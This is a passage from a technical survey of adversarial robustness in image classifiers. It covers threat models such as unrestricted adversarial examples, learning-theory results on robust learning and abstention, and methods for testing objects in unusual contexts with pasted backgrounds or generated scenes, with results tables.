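The guarantee requires knowing the correct label of every possible picture. In practice, Muthukumar and colleagues estimate the unsafe directions by drawing lines from x to training pictures of other classes. On ImageNet, the resulting sets included heavy noise, blur and compression but excluded changes that altered the label. In one example, noise, motion blur and a change in saturation each moved some pixel value by 240 of the 255 possible levels, and a rose hip was still recognisable. The sets are also convex, so any blend of two permitted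 changes is also permitted. This makes it practical to find the nearest permitted picture. Muthukumar and colleagues adapted AutoAttack to the new sets and ran it on leading models from RobustBench.

Projected Displacement answers part of the objection, since a change can look large and still count as safe. A new background is a harder case than blur. Suppose a training photograph shows a snowmobile on the same glacier that the attacker wants to put behind the sofa. The line from the sofa picture to the snowmobile picture is an unsafe direction, and replacing the background moves the sofa picture a long way along it. If the background accounts for a share b of the squared difference between the two photographs, and the label would change a fraction c of the way along the line, the formula gives a threat of at least b/c. With b = 0.7 and c = 0.5, the threat is at least 1.4. A change that just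 reaches the point where the label changes has a threat of 1, so the new background counts as more dangerous than that, although the sofa is untouched. This problem is especially likely in unusual contexts, because other objects often appear in places where sofas never do.

The method lets a developer specify which parts of the picture matter, for example with a mask of the object's outline. If changes outside the sofa counted for nothing, every background would have zero threat, and the set would include the glacier. It would also include a background containing a lorry and any pattern of background pixels that happened to fool the model. A gradient search would probably find such patterns long before it found a glacier, as Gilmer and colleagues' attack on background pixels suggests.

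## Fourth view: allow any input that people would label without doubt

Every attack set described so far has a boundary, and an attacker can look for pictures just outside it. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, propose removing the boundary and letting the attacker submit any picture, as long as people agree about what it shows. If everyone sees a bird in a picture and the classifier confidently labels it "bicycle", the classifier is wrong, however the attacker made the picture.

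Their case rests partly on the claim that defences against one kind of change don't carry over to another, which the earlier experiments confirm. They also calculate how little a norm limit covers. With a limit of 16 levels, each pixel can take at most 32 of its 256 values, or one eighth. An ImageNet picture in their example has 52,441 pixels, so the attack set around it holds at most (1/8)^52,441 of all possible pictures. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost all possible pictures are noise that nobody could label. The better argument is that real attackers have no reason to stay within such a limit, and accidental changes can exceed it too.

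This attacker must submit a picture of a bird but may choose any bird, so its inputs are what Gilmer and colleagues call content-constrained. There is no original picture x to copy the label from, so people have to supply it. Brown and colleagues also let the model abstain, or give no answer, but it must never make a confident mistake.

### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Brown and colleagues designed a contest in which defenders submit models and attackers submit pictures. A model has to answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". They chose this task because people find it easy and standard classifiers can reach perfect accuracy on ordinary test pictures, while a program without machine learning probably could not do it.

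Attackers receive the trained model, the code that runs it and the code that trained it. Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, suggest that they might take photographs, render 3D scenes, edit several pictures together or use an image generator. At least three people then judge each picture. It counts only if all of them agree on the following points:

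- The picture definitely contains one of the two objects and definitely does not contain the other, even as a toy or a drawing.
- The largest bird or bicycle fills at least half of the picture, and all of it is visible.
- The object is real, or a rendering that looks like a photograph.

The rules exclude any picture whose label even one judge doubts, and they also exclude pictures of a bird riding a bicycle. They favour the defender by design.

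A model that always abstained would never make a mistake, so a defence must also meet a minimum standard on a private set of clean pictures. The proposal states this standard in two ways. One requires 80% accuracy. The other, which is stricter, lets the model abstain on up to 20% of the pictures but requires a correct answer on all the rest. On attackers' pictures, the model may abstain without limit.

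A new defence must also withstand every attack already submitted. A review board then chooses promising defences and offers a small prize for breaking each one. Attackers may submit up to ten pictures a day, and the organisers publish them every week. A defence is broken if it confidently mislabels one valid picture, though the defender can appeal if the picture seems ambiguous. The first defence to survive for 90 days wins half the total prize money. Before paying, the board reviews every submitted picture again to check that the judges' rejections were correct.

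### The warm-up and what came after it

Before opening the contest, the organisers wanted models to withstand three fixed attacks: a grid search over rotations and shifts, and two attacks that make small pixel changes without using the model's gradients. Brown and colleagues expected some defences to pass without being robust, and they built one to show this. It added random noise to the input and reported only a 0 or 1 for each class, which stopped both pixel attacks by hiding the information they needed.

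The table gives the main results from the project's GitHub page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*. Each figure is the model's accuracy after it abstains on 20% of the pictures.

| Defence | Date | Clean | Rotations and shifts | Pixel changes, ℓ∞ | Pixel changes, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, trained on ImageNet | September 2018 | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| None, trained on birds and bicycles | October 2018 | 98.8% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
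| Zhang and Li | January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Qin and Uesato | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Qin and Uesato's perfect score should have ended the warm-up. In a status note from April 2020, kept in Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, a stored copy of the project page, the organisers said they were checking that entry and preparing to launch the full contest. The code last changed in September 2020, and Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, a listing from December 2025, shows nothing later. None of these pages names a defence that entered the full contest, or a winner, so the contest apparently never opened.

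The warm-up therefore leaves the original question unanswered. It took fifteen months to produce a model that withstood three attacks known in advance, two of them norm-bounded. Nobody has published a test of that model against attackers who have full access to it and can take their own photographs.

### A competition that kept the original picture

*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest that drew about a hundred teams and 3,007 submissions. All the teams were attackers, who received ImageNet photographs and could alter them visibly but had to preserve their meaning.

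In the final stage, five people compared each successful attack with its original. If a majority decided that the meaning had changed, the attack scored zero. They also rated the picture's quality on a five-level scale, and the average counted towards the score. Human judging was too slow for the earlier stages, which instead multiplied the attack's success rate by two automatic measures, one of how natural the pictures looked as a group and one of their LPIPS distance from the originals. The organisers added the LPIPS measure to stop teams from submitting unrelated pictures found online.

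That rule removes much of the freedom that Brown and colleagues wanted to allow, since an unrelated photograph of the right object is a valid attack in their contest. The scoring also rewarded attackers for making small changes. Although the competition was billed as unrestricted, the winning team used a norm-bounded attack, searching for the smallest ℓ∞ change that would fool the classifier and starting at four levels per pixel value.

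### What a learner can achieve against any known attack set

Contests can reveal failures but cannot prove that none remain. Learning theory offers proofs under some strong assumptions. It treats a classifier as a rule that answers yes or no, and a learner as a method that picks a rule from labelled examples. The examples are independent random draws from the same source that produces later inputs, before an attacker replaces any of them. A rule's *robust risk* is the probability that a random input x has at least one substitute in S(x) that the rule misclassifies.

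The learner starts from a class of candidate rules, such as all networks of a certain design. The *VC dimension* of the class, d, is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination. For example, suppose each rule labels the numbers between some a and b "yes" and all others "no". These rules can label any two numbers in all four combinations, but with three numbers, none can label the smallest and largest "yes" and the middle one "no", so the VC dimension is two. In ordinary learning, a class is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The learner can then choose any rule in the class that fits a large enough set of examples.

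*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) shows that this recipe can fail under attack. A *proper* learner must return a rule from the class, as adversarial training does when it returns one network of the chosen design. The paper gives a class of VC dimension one and an attack set for which no proper learner succeeds with any number of examples, even though some rule in the class has zero robust risk.

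A small case of the construction has 300 possible inputs, all with the correct answer yes and with attack sets that do not overlap. Each rule in the class says yes everywhere except at 100 weak spots, one in the attack set of each of 100 inputs, and no two rules share a weak spot. One rule is picked, and only the 200 inputs on which it has no weak spot are used. A learner trained on 100 of these can find a rule that is robust on them, but it has no information about which of the remaining 200 of the 300 inputs are in use. On average, an attacker will succeed against the learner's chosen rule on at least a quarter of the inputs. More examples would solve this small case, so the full proof combines infinitely many cases of growing size.

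An *improper* learner may return a rule from outside the class. Here it could return the majority vote of any three rules in the class. No two of them err on the same input, so on every input at least two of them output yes and the majority is always correct. Montasser and colleagues prove that some improper learner works for every class of finite VC dimension and every attack set. If the class contains a rule with zero robust risk, the learner can reach a risk of at most ε. Otherwise, it can come within ε of the risk of the best rule in the class.

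Their method needed many examples. Ordinary learning needs roughly d/ε when a perfect rule exists, and the 2019 bound multiplied this by the dual VC dimension, which can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, or 2,047 for d = 10. Two papers from 2026 removed this factor. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, runs robust training on many random samples of the data and takes a majority vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, use a similar vote and also cover the case in which no rule is perfect. These results show that, in the worst case over all sources of data, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning.

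The amount of computation remains large. Montasser proves that, for some classes, any learner that uses robust training as a ready-made step must run that step at least as many times as the dual VC dimension, however many examples it has. With d = 10, this can mean 2,047 complete rounds of adversarial training.

These theorems cover rotations, stickers and backgrounds, but they assume that the learner knows S(x) and can search it perfectly. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets (2021)* weakens the first assumption. Its learner does not know S(x) but can call on a perfect attacker, which finds a successful attack whenever one exists.

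Neither version helps much with the bird-or-bicycle contest. There, the attack set for a photograph of a bird would be every picture that people would label "bird" without doubt. A learner that knew this set would already know the correct labels. Making the set even larger doesn't help either. As Montasser and colleagues point out, if the attacker can replace any input with any other and the label stays fixed, the best possible rule gives the same answer to everything.

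### Abstaining on inputs that nobody foresaw

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops the attack set. The training inputs come from one source, P, but the test inputs can be anything. In return, the learner is allowed to abstain, and it sees all the test inputs, without labels, before it has to answer.

It needs abstention because an attacker could send inputs so unlike the training examples that nothing in the data determines their labels. It also needs the unlabelled test inputs, because an attacker could find one input that the model gets wrong and send many copies of it. Each copy might look ordinary, and only the unusual number of them would reveal the attack.

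Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. It trains a rule, h, on the labelled examples.
2. It searches the class for a rival rule that agrees with h on every training input but disagrees with it on many test inputs.
3. It abstains on every input where the two disagree.
4. It repeats the search on the remaining test inputs until no rival disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test set.

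The correct rule is one of the possible rivals. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the test inputs that it still answers, the correct rule would disagree with h there, and the search could not have stopped. The algorithm also never rejects a training input, so it will rarely reject new inputs from the same source.

The theorem for an attacker assumes that the correct rule belongs to a class of VC dimension d, that it does not change between training and testing, and that the program can always find the best-fitting rule in the class. The learner has n labelled examples. The attacker knows the data, the algorithm and h, takes n fresh inputs from P, and replaces as many of them as it likes with anything. With probability at least 1 − δ, wrong answers then make up at most a share ε of the test set, and the algorithm would abstain on at most a share ε of the n fresh inputs in their original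 form, where

**ε = √( (2d/n) × log₂(2n) ) + (1/n) × log₂(1/δ)**

With d = 10 and a million inputs of each kind, ε is about 2%. With the same number of inputs and d above roughly 24,000, ε exceeds 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Large neural networks can have VC dimensions in the millions, so the theorem gives no useful bound for the classifiers in this field. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some classes, the combined rate of errors and rejections cannot fall faster than √(d/n), whereas ordinary learning achieves about d/n.

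A small experiment with handwriting tested the idea. The training set held eight lower-case letters. In one test, half of the inputs were copies of a few letters that the classifier got wrong, each with one pixel slightly altered. In another, half were capitals. A simplified version of the method trained a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, and abstained when an input clearly belonged to the test set. It kept both errors and unnecessary rejections low. SelectiveNet, a leading abstaining classifier that evaluates each input separately, did very well on the capitals but failed on the repeated errors.

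Both methods mostly refused to label the capitals, although any reader can see that "A" and "a" are the same letter. The theorem allows this because it limits abstention only on inputs like the training examples. A learner can reject every test input and still satisfy the theorem if those inputs have nothing in common with the training examples, so it could also reject every sofa on a glacier. The contest rules would also have let a defence win by abstaining on every bird in an unfamiliar place. Abstaining may be good enough for a system that can hand difficult cases to a person, but a car that has to decide whether to brake needs an answer and cannot wait to collect a batch of test pictures first.

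Later work has concentrated on computation. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that accepting or rejecting the whole test set at once is in general no easier than deciding input by input. Both are hard even for rules that compare a weighted sum with a threshold, unless the learner can choose inputs and ask for their labels before it sees the test set. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives much faster algorithms for training data with a convenient mathematical form, such as a bell-shaped distribution, but photographs have no such form. Practical research on abstention has mostly tested it on inputs from the same source as the training data, according to *Know When to Abstain* (2025).

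### Judges, doubtful pictures and the missing search

Relying on human judgement takes a lot of labour. A hundred passes of norm-bounded training through CIFAR-10 produce five million attacked pictures, and having three people judge each one would take fifteen million decisions. Judges can manage ten pictures per attacker per day in a contest, but that is far too few to train on. Automated label checks could reduce the work if they are reliable enough.

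The demand for unanimity also leaves out many pictures that matter. Brown and colleagues accept that a model may be able to avoid all confident mistakes only on tasks without ambiguity, and ImageNet is ambiguous. Kaufmann and colleagues' raters chose the correct label for 95.4% of unaltered pictures. If three raters were each right that often, independently of one another, all three would be right only 87% of the time. The contest also excluded any object that was partly hidden or filled less than half of the picture. That would rule out most pedestrians seen from a car, so a model could pass this test and still be dangerous on the road.

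The most practical difficulty for adversarial training is that this view provides no method for the inner search. Projected gradient descent cannot search for "a picture that everyone would call a bird."

But a test does not have to come with a training method. Evaluators run AutoAttack on models regardless of how developers trained them, and a defender in the contest could have used any of the other three views, or none. Keeping the test separate from the training method also helps because developers cannot train on the exact attacks that the test will use. The contest would also have replaced the inner search with people, who can think of attacks that nobody has listed.

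That argument holds for the view as a standard of success, but the view makes the result depend on how hard attackers try. If nobody breaks a model in ninety days, the model may be robust, or the prize may have been too small to attract much effort. A single misclassified picture also counts as a break, whether the model fails on half of all birds or on one in a billion. A developer who wants to know whether a change in training has helped needs a measure of partial progress, which requires choosing a definite set of pictures.

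## Can an object in an unusual context be defined as an attack?

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one photograph, pasted it at different positions in a photograph of a living room, and ran an object detector on each result. In many positions the detector missed the elephant, and in one it labelled the elephant "chair". Adding the elephant also changed the detector's output for other objects, sometimes without touching them. The detector stopped reporting a cup and a book, and it relabelled a chair as a couch. It had trained on COCO, a collection of photographs labelled with 80 kinds of object, including all of these.

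These failures were easy to find without gradients. A program moved the pasted object across the photograph in ten-pixel steps, producing about a thousand pictures, and the detector made errors on many of them. In a closer test on 29 pictures, the pasted object disturbed the detector's results for the original objects at 20.6% of positions, by a fairly loose standard. When Rosenfeld and colleagues counted only positions where the pasted object covered none of the other objects, the figure was 4.5%.

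The unusual setting only partly explains the errors. Similar errors appeared when the program copied an object to another place in its own photograph, where the surrounding objects were normal for it. Pasting also leaves sharp edges that real photographs lack. Rosenfeld and colleagues mainly attribute the errors to detectors mixing an object's features with those of its surroundings. In one picture, the detector labelled a partly hidden cat "zebra". Blanking everything around the cat corrected the label, but filling the area further out with random noise changed it to "dog".

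Newer models still have this weakness. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that modern detectors, classifiers and models trained on images and text scored 5 to 11 points lower on real photographs of objects in unlikely combinations. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) found similar problems in 18 vision-language models.

### Object, background, position and scale

A pasted picture depends on four choices: the object o, the background b, the position p and the scale s. If C is the program that combines them, and o is the object cut out of photograph x, the attack set is

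**S(x) = { C(o, b, p, s) : b in B, p in P, s in R }**

where B is a stock of backgrounds, and P and R are the permitted positions and scales. The attacker chooses whole backgrounds from B and cannot design their pixels, which keeps out the meaningless patterns that a gradient search would find.

This set fits the usual training objective. The label is also fairly reliable, because the program copies the object's own pixels. It stays correct as long as the object is large enough to recognise, nothing is in front of it, and the background contains no other object that would be an equally good answer. A developer can enforce these conditions by limiting the object's scale and position and cleaning the backgrounds beforehand.

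The search is large but manageable. With 1,000 backgrounds, 1,000 positions and five scales, each object has five million possible pictures. The program can't follow a gradient from one background to another, so it would have to draw combinations at random and keep the one on which the model does worst, as Engstrom and colleagues did with rotations.

However, the formula does not distinguish unusual contexts from ordinary ones. If B includes living rooms, S(x) contains the sofa in all of them as well as the sofa on a glacier. To limit the attack set to unusual contexts, a developer must add a condition such as u(o, b, p, s) ≥ t, where u measures how unusual the scene is and t is a threshold. Without such a measure, a developer also cannot say which contexts a robustness result covers.

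Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, offer a formal definition of an unrestricted adversarial example that could help with the label. It has three conditions:

- The label that people most often give the changed picture is the same one they most often give the original.
- The model labels the original correctly and the changed picture incorrectly.
- People rate the changed picture as looking about as unedited as the original, within a fixed tolerance.

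The first two conditions suit a context change well. The third would exclude most pasted elephants, and might even exclude a genuine photograph of a sofa on a glacier if viewers assumed someone had edited it. It is also strict for existing attacks: Fazlija and colleagues showed six of them to 346 people, and all six failed. A developer interested in context would do better to drop this condition, but would still need a way to measure how unusual the context is.

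### Measuring how unusual a context is

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, built a test set called ImageNet-OOC1k to study what happens as an object and its background become less related. They cut 12,321 objects out of ImageNet photographs, used a program to fill the gaps in 1,137 of the photographs, and checked each result by eye. This left empty backgrounds that had each once contained a known object. They pasted objects into 260 of these backgrounds at random positions, usually at about half the picture's width or height, to make 953,862 new pictures.

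Their measure of distance comes from the last layer of an image classifier, which holds a list of weights for each class. The classifier scores a class by multiplying the picture's features by that class's weights, so two classes with similar lists respond to similar features. If uᵢ and uⱼ are the lists for classes i and j, the distance between them is

**D(i, j) = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (‖uᵢ‖ × ‖uⱼ‖)**

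This distance is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are unrelated. Bersch and colleagues computed it for ten classifiers, put the results on a common scale and averaged them. They defined the distance between an object and a background as the distance between the object's class and the class of the object originally in that background.

That last step is a weak point. Suppose one glacier photograph originally showed a snowmobile and another showed a penguin. With those objects removed, the two glaciers may look alike, yet the measure puts a sofa at a different distance from each. However, an empty background does keep some trace of the removed object. Six classifiers correctly named that object for an average of 13.3% of the empty backgrounds, compared with 0.1% expected from guessing.

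All 35 models tested became less accurate as the distance grew. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points between the nearest and farthest pairings, averaging 14.5. The average fall was still 9.9 points after Bersch and colleagues allowed for position, scale and the difficulty of individual objects and backgrounds, so most of it seems to depend on the pairing.

The result depends heavily on the distance measure. Bersch and colleagues re-sorted the same pictures and model outputs by other kinds of distance.

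| Source of the distance between classes | Average accuracy from nearest to farthest |
|---|---|
| Last layers of ten classifiers | Falls by 14.5 points |
| New last layer trained on DINOv2's features | Falls by 10.2 points |
| Likeness of example photographs, also by DINOv2's features | Falls, then rises to 2.2 points above the start |
| Text descriptions of the classes, compared by CLIP | Falls, then rises above the start |
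| Steps between classes in WordNet, a dictionary arranged as a tree | Falls, then rises again |

Only the ordering of the pictures changed between these rows. A developer who used the first measure to select the most unusual tenth of the scenes would get a hard test. The text measure would select different scenes and probably give an easier test, so choosing the measure is part of choosing the threat model.

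The first measure uses classifiers to predict where classifiers will fail, which might seem circular. Bersch and colleagues partly address this concern by showing that models from families that contributed nothing to the measure still lost 13.3 points, compared with 15.4 for the models that contributed. But the measure describes how classifiers tell classes apart, and nobody has tested whether it matches what people find unusual, which is what "a familiar object in a strange place" ordinarily means.

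A search for the highest loss would not always find the strangest setting either. For 76 of the 260 backgrounds, accuracy tended to rise with distance. Most of the backgrounds where accuracy fell strongly were natural scenes, while accuracy rose more often in indoor and other human settings. This may be because people put all sorts of things on tables and floors, but Bersch and colleagues did not test this.

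Gairola and colleagues measure unusualness by counting which objects appear together in COCO. If p(i) is the share of photographs that contain object i, and p(i, j) is the share that contain both i and j, their score is

**NPMI(i, j) = log[ p(i, j) / (p(i) × p(j)) ] / (−log p(i, j))**

The name stands for normalised pointwise mutual information. Suppose toasters appear in 1% of photographs, microwaves in 2%, and both together in 0.5%. By chance they would appear together in 0.02%, so they co-occur 25 times as often as chance predicts, and the score is log 25 / log 200 ≈ 0.61. Unrelated objects score 0, and objects that almost never co-occur score close to −1. In COCO, a toaster and a car have a low score, and a toaster and a giraffe never appear together.

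Anyone can check a count, but counting ignores where things are, so a car in the sky above a road would score as normal. In *Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues*, Acharya, Roy and colleagues (2022) also use an object's relative size and position. Their program labels an object twice, once from its appearance alone and once with information from the objects around it, and treats a large disagreement between the labels as a sign that the object is out of context. On their collection of about 106,000 pasted pictures, it scored 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In a threat model, though, it would have the same drawback as perceptual distances, because an attacker can also fool the network that does the measuring.

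Both methods also rely on other objects in the picture. COCO's 80 kinds of object don't include glaciers, so the counts give no score to a sofa alone on the ice, and a program that compares the sofa with its neighbours has little to compare it with.

### Generating scenes from captions

Pasting objects onto new backgrounds is limited to the backgrounds someone has collected, and the results often look fake. A text-to-image generator doesn't need such a collection, but the inner search must then choose among captions, which don't provide a gradient as a learned attack set does.

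Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, used captions to edit real photographs:

1. One model writes a caption for the photograph.
2. A language model changes one thing in the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the style of picture. It had learned to do this from about 600 examples.
3. A filter discards edits that come too close in meaning to the correct label, since these may have changed the labelled object itself.
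4. An image generator alters the photograph to match the new caption and tries to leave everything else alone.
5. A second filter compares the change in the picture with the change in the caption and discards poor matches.

They applied this to 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers are known to rely on context. As a control, they ran the photographs through the generator without editing them.

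| Model | Original photographs | Regenerated without edits | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 48.3% |

The control makes it unlikely that the generator caused the drop. Background changes affected the models' confidence most. These are average results, because LANCE does not search for the worst-case edit.

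In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) added that search. They also started from a plain caption, such as "a photo of a dragonfly", instead of the original photograph.

1. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, writes ten variations. Each one adds another thing to the scene, changes how the dragonfly looks, or changes the setting. The word "dragonfly" has to stay.
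2. A second language model computes the perplexity of each caption, which measures how unexpected its words are. A perplexity of 80 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 80 equally likely words. The program discards captions at or above this level.
3. An image generator, SDXL, draws one picture for each remaining caption.
4. An object detector, OWL-ViT, looks for a dragonfly in each picture, and the program discards those in which it finds none.
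5. A ResNet-50 classifier computes the loss on each remaining picture, and the program keeps the picture with the highest loss.
6. The caption of that picture becomes the new starting point, and the program repeats the process for up to three rounds.

In their example, the first round added a blurred pond in the background, the second surrounded the dragonfly with tiny orbiting planets, and the third placed it on a porcelain teacup. Steps 1 to 5 amount to an inner search for a context change, in which the attacker chooses among the captions. The next table gives the average accuracy of four ImageNet classifiers on the pictures the search kept, for each of three image generators.

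| Image generator | One edit | Two edits | Three edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 77.0% | 49.5% | 24.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 69.3% | 45.8% | 21.8% |
| PixArt-Σ | 61.3% | 40.5% | 21.3% |

A separate test with SDXL gave 31.6% after three edits. The ResNet-50 that guided the search was one of the four classifiers, but stronger models also failed on pictures chosen to fool it. Accuracy fell by about 45% across five collections of photographs.

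Sivakumar and colleagues also generated pictures from the plain captions, and accuracy on these was either higher than on real photographs or within about one point of it. This shows that classifiers can handle synthetic pictures of a single object, but not that the generator still draws the object properly when the caption also includes planets and a teacup. The 16-point gap between SDXL and PixArt-Σ after one edit suggests that the generator itself has some effect on accuracy.

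They then tested four versions of ResNet-50. One had ordinary training, one had adversarial training against small pixel changes, and two were trained with methods, including AugMix, designed to help with unfamiliar kinds of picture. None of the three methods significantly improved accuracy at any stage, which agrees with the earlier evidence that training against small changes does little to help a model with a new scene.

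The 45% figure covers more than unusual settings. In a test on 268 photographs, adding another object to the scene did almost as much harm as all kinds of edit combined, while changing the setting did less. The most effective single addition was a hot-air balloon, which was the hardest option for all six classifiers used to guide searches on 569 pictures. But ImageNet has a class for balloons, so a classifier that outputs "balloon" for a picture of a dragonfly and a balloon has named something in the picture, and the test still counts this as an error. Brown and colleagues' contest avoided this problem by excluding any picture that contained both of its objects, whereas OWL-ViT checks only that the dragonfly is present.

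The perplexity filter keeps out nonsense by rejecting captions whose words are too unexpected, but a caption that puts a sofa on a glacier is also less expected than one that puts it in a living room. A strict limit would therefore exclude from the threat model many of the scenes that the developer wants to study. The limit of 80 was loose enough to let through the orbiting planets.

### Why a search for high loss finds wrong labels

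To check the detector, Sivakumar and colleagues showed 699 generated pictures to seven people and asked whether each contained the labelled object. People and the detector agreed on 521 pictures, or 75%. According to the person who viewed each picture, the detector accepted 79 that lacked the object and rejected 99 that contained it. The supplement gives the detector's precision as 84%, meaning that 16% of the accepted pictures lacked the object. The main text calls this figure recall, which is the share of pictures containing the object that the detector accepts, but the counts fit precision better.

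An error rate of 16% might be tolerable if the program chose accepted pictures at random, since 84% of the training pictures would have the right label. The inner search makes the problem much worse. Suppose ten candidates pass the detector and each has an independent 16% chance of lacking the object. The chance that all ten contain the object is 0.84¹⁰ ≈ 0.17, so there is an 83% chance that at least one does not.

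The search is then likely to choose the wrong picture. Cross-entropy loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gives the label. Suppose nine of the ten pictures show a dragonfly, and the classifier gives "dragonfly" a probability between 0.95 and 0.2 for each, so their losses lie between 0.05 and 1.6. The tenth shows only a teacup beside a pond, and the classifier correctly gives "dragonfly" a probability of 0.001. Its loss is 6.9, so the program keeps this picture and trains the classifier to call a teacup a dragonfly.

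The problem grows as the classifier improves. A weak classifier makes real mistakes with high losses, so the search may return one of those instead of a mislabelled picture. A perfect classifier would have a low loss on every correctly labelled picture, so the search would return a mislabelled picture whenever there was one, which in this example is 83% of the time.

The real candidates cannot be this independent. If they were, even a perfect classifier would score only about 17%, but the four classifiers averaged 77.0% after one edit. The errors probably cluster in later rounds, where captions are longer, and in classes that the generator or detector handles badly. Some of the 79 may also be human mistakes, since only one person judged each picture and many ImageNet classes are dog breeds. The exact share of wrong labels among the kept pictures is therefore unknown, but it is probably higher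 than among the candidates.

Experiments on ordinary training data support this. In a test reported in *Prioritized training on points that are learnable* (2021), researchers gave random labels to 10% of the examples in three image datasets. The highest-loss examples were overwhelmingly the mislabelled ones, and training on the highest-loss examples in each batch severely reduced performance. The fuller version, *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (2022), reports the same weakness with more realistic errors, such as labels swapped between digits that look alike.

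Discarding the pictures with the highest loss to remove mislabelled ones would also remove some of the most useful pictures. *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023) found that difficult and mislabelled examples both have high loss and low confidence, so a filter based on either measure tends to remove both.

More careful checking is a better answer. With ten independent candidates, the error rate would have to be about 0.5% to keep the chance of at least one wrong label below 5%. LANCE's error rate is higher. Fifteen people looked at 50 of its pictures and judged that the original label was still plausible for 95%. At that rate, ten candidates would include at least one error 40% of the time. The errors can also be hard to foresee. One photograph labeled "space bar" showed a typewriter. LANCE changed the typewriter into a stapler, which has no space bar, and the filter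 detected no conflict because the caption edit did not involve the label.

Gairola and colleagues show how much checking a cleaner set requires. For their synthetic test, STRANGE-Bench, a generator draws each scene up to three times, stopping once a segmentation program, which traces the outlines of objects, finds everything named in the caption. Other detectors then look for objects not in the caption. If they find any, the pipeline rejects the scene or marks those areas to be ignored. Only 44.6% of the rendered scenes entered the final set, partly because the researchers trimmed some groups to equal size.

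People also listed what they saw in 200 scenes from an earlier version with lighter checks. They named the main object in 98.3% of scenes where it appeared alone and 97.3% of scenes where it appeared with objects it never appears with in COCO. The accuracy of a classifier built on DINOv3, a recent vision model, fell from 98.0% to 67.0%. This is the best evidence that an unusual context can leave the label clear to people and still greatly reduce a modern classifier's accuracy.

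Automatic checks have another drawback, because a detector is itself a vision model that has trouble with unusual contexts. In one of Sivakumar and colleagues' examples, OWL-ViT rejected a picture of a dragonfly against a turtle, where the insect was harder to see. The 99 sound pictures that it rejected may include some of the most useful for training a classifier. Stricter checking removes more of these pictures, so the attack set becomes easier where vision models share a weakness.

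### The cost of repeating the search

Sivakumar and colleagues' three rounds take 1.68 minutes per original image on one graphics processor (GPU), while LANCE takes 19.35 minutes for a single round. The newer method is fast enough for testing, since it would process the 9,950 ImageNet photographs the team started from in about 12 days on one GPU.

Searching once for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures, at 1.68 minutes per picture, would take about 2.15 million minutes, or 4.1 GPU-years. A thousand GPUs could finish in a day and a half. But adversarial training has to repeat the search on every pass through the data, so a hundred passes would take about 410 GPU-years, before any extra checking of labels.

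Pasting takes far less compute. Bersch and colleagues made their 953,862 pictures in about 3.5 hours on ordinary processors, and ran 35 models on them and some control pictures in 86 GPU-hours, or about 114 pictures a second per GPU. At that speed, testing ten random backgrounds for every ImageNet training picture would take about 31 GPU-hours per pass, less than a thousandth of the compute for the caption search. The developer would also need to outline the object in every training picture, but only once.

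A developer could generate fewer scenes by making one collection and reusing it throughout training. The pictures chosen to fool ResNet-50 also fooled eight other models, so a fixed collection should remain difficult for some time. However, the attacker would no longer respond to what the model had learned.

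## Does training help with objects in unusual contexts, and must it seek the worst case?

The simplest way to train a classifier for unusual contexts is to cut objects out of photographs, paste them onto randomly chosen backgrounds and train on the results, without an attacker. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues tested this training in *Noise or Signal* (2020). They also measured how much harm a background can do when it is chosen to mislead the classifier, but they did not train on the most harmful backgrounds.

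### Random backgrounds

Xiao and colleagues made ImageNet-9 by grouping some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, insect and vehicle. It has 5,045 training pictures and 450 test pictures per class. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto three kinds of background. The first came from another picture of the same class and the second from a picture of a random class. The third came from the next class in a fixed order, so every object in a class got a background from the same wrong class.

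The background gap is the difference in accuracy between same-class and random-class backgrounds. Pasting leaves rough edges in both kinds of image, so the gap mostly reflects the background's content.

| Training pictures | Original test pictures | Same-class backgrounds | Random-class backgrounds | Next-class backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 48.8% |
| Random-class backgrounds | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 71.1% |
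| Next-class backgrounds | 52.3% | 48.5% | 53.3% | 78.1% |
| Original, four times as many | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 71.2% |

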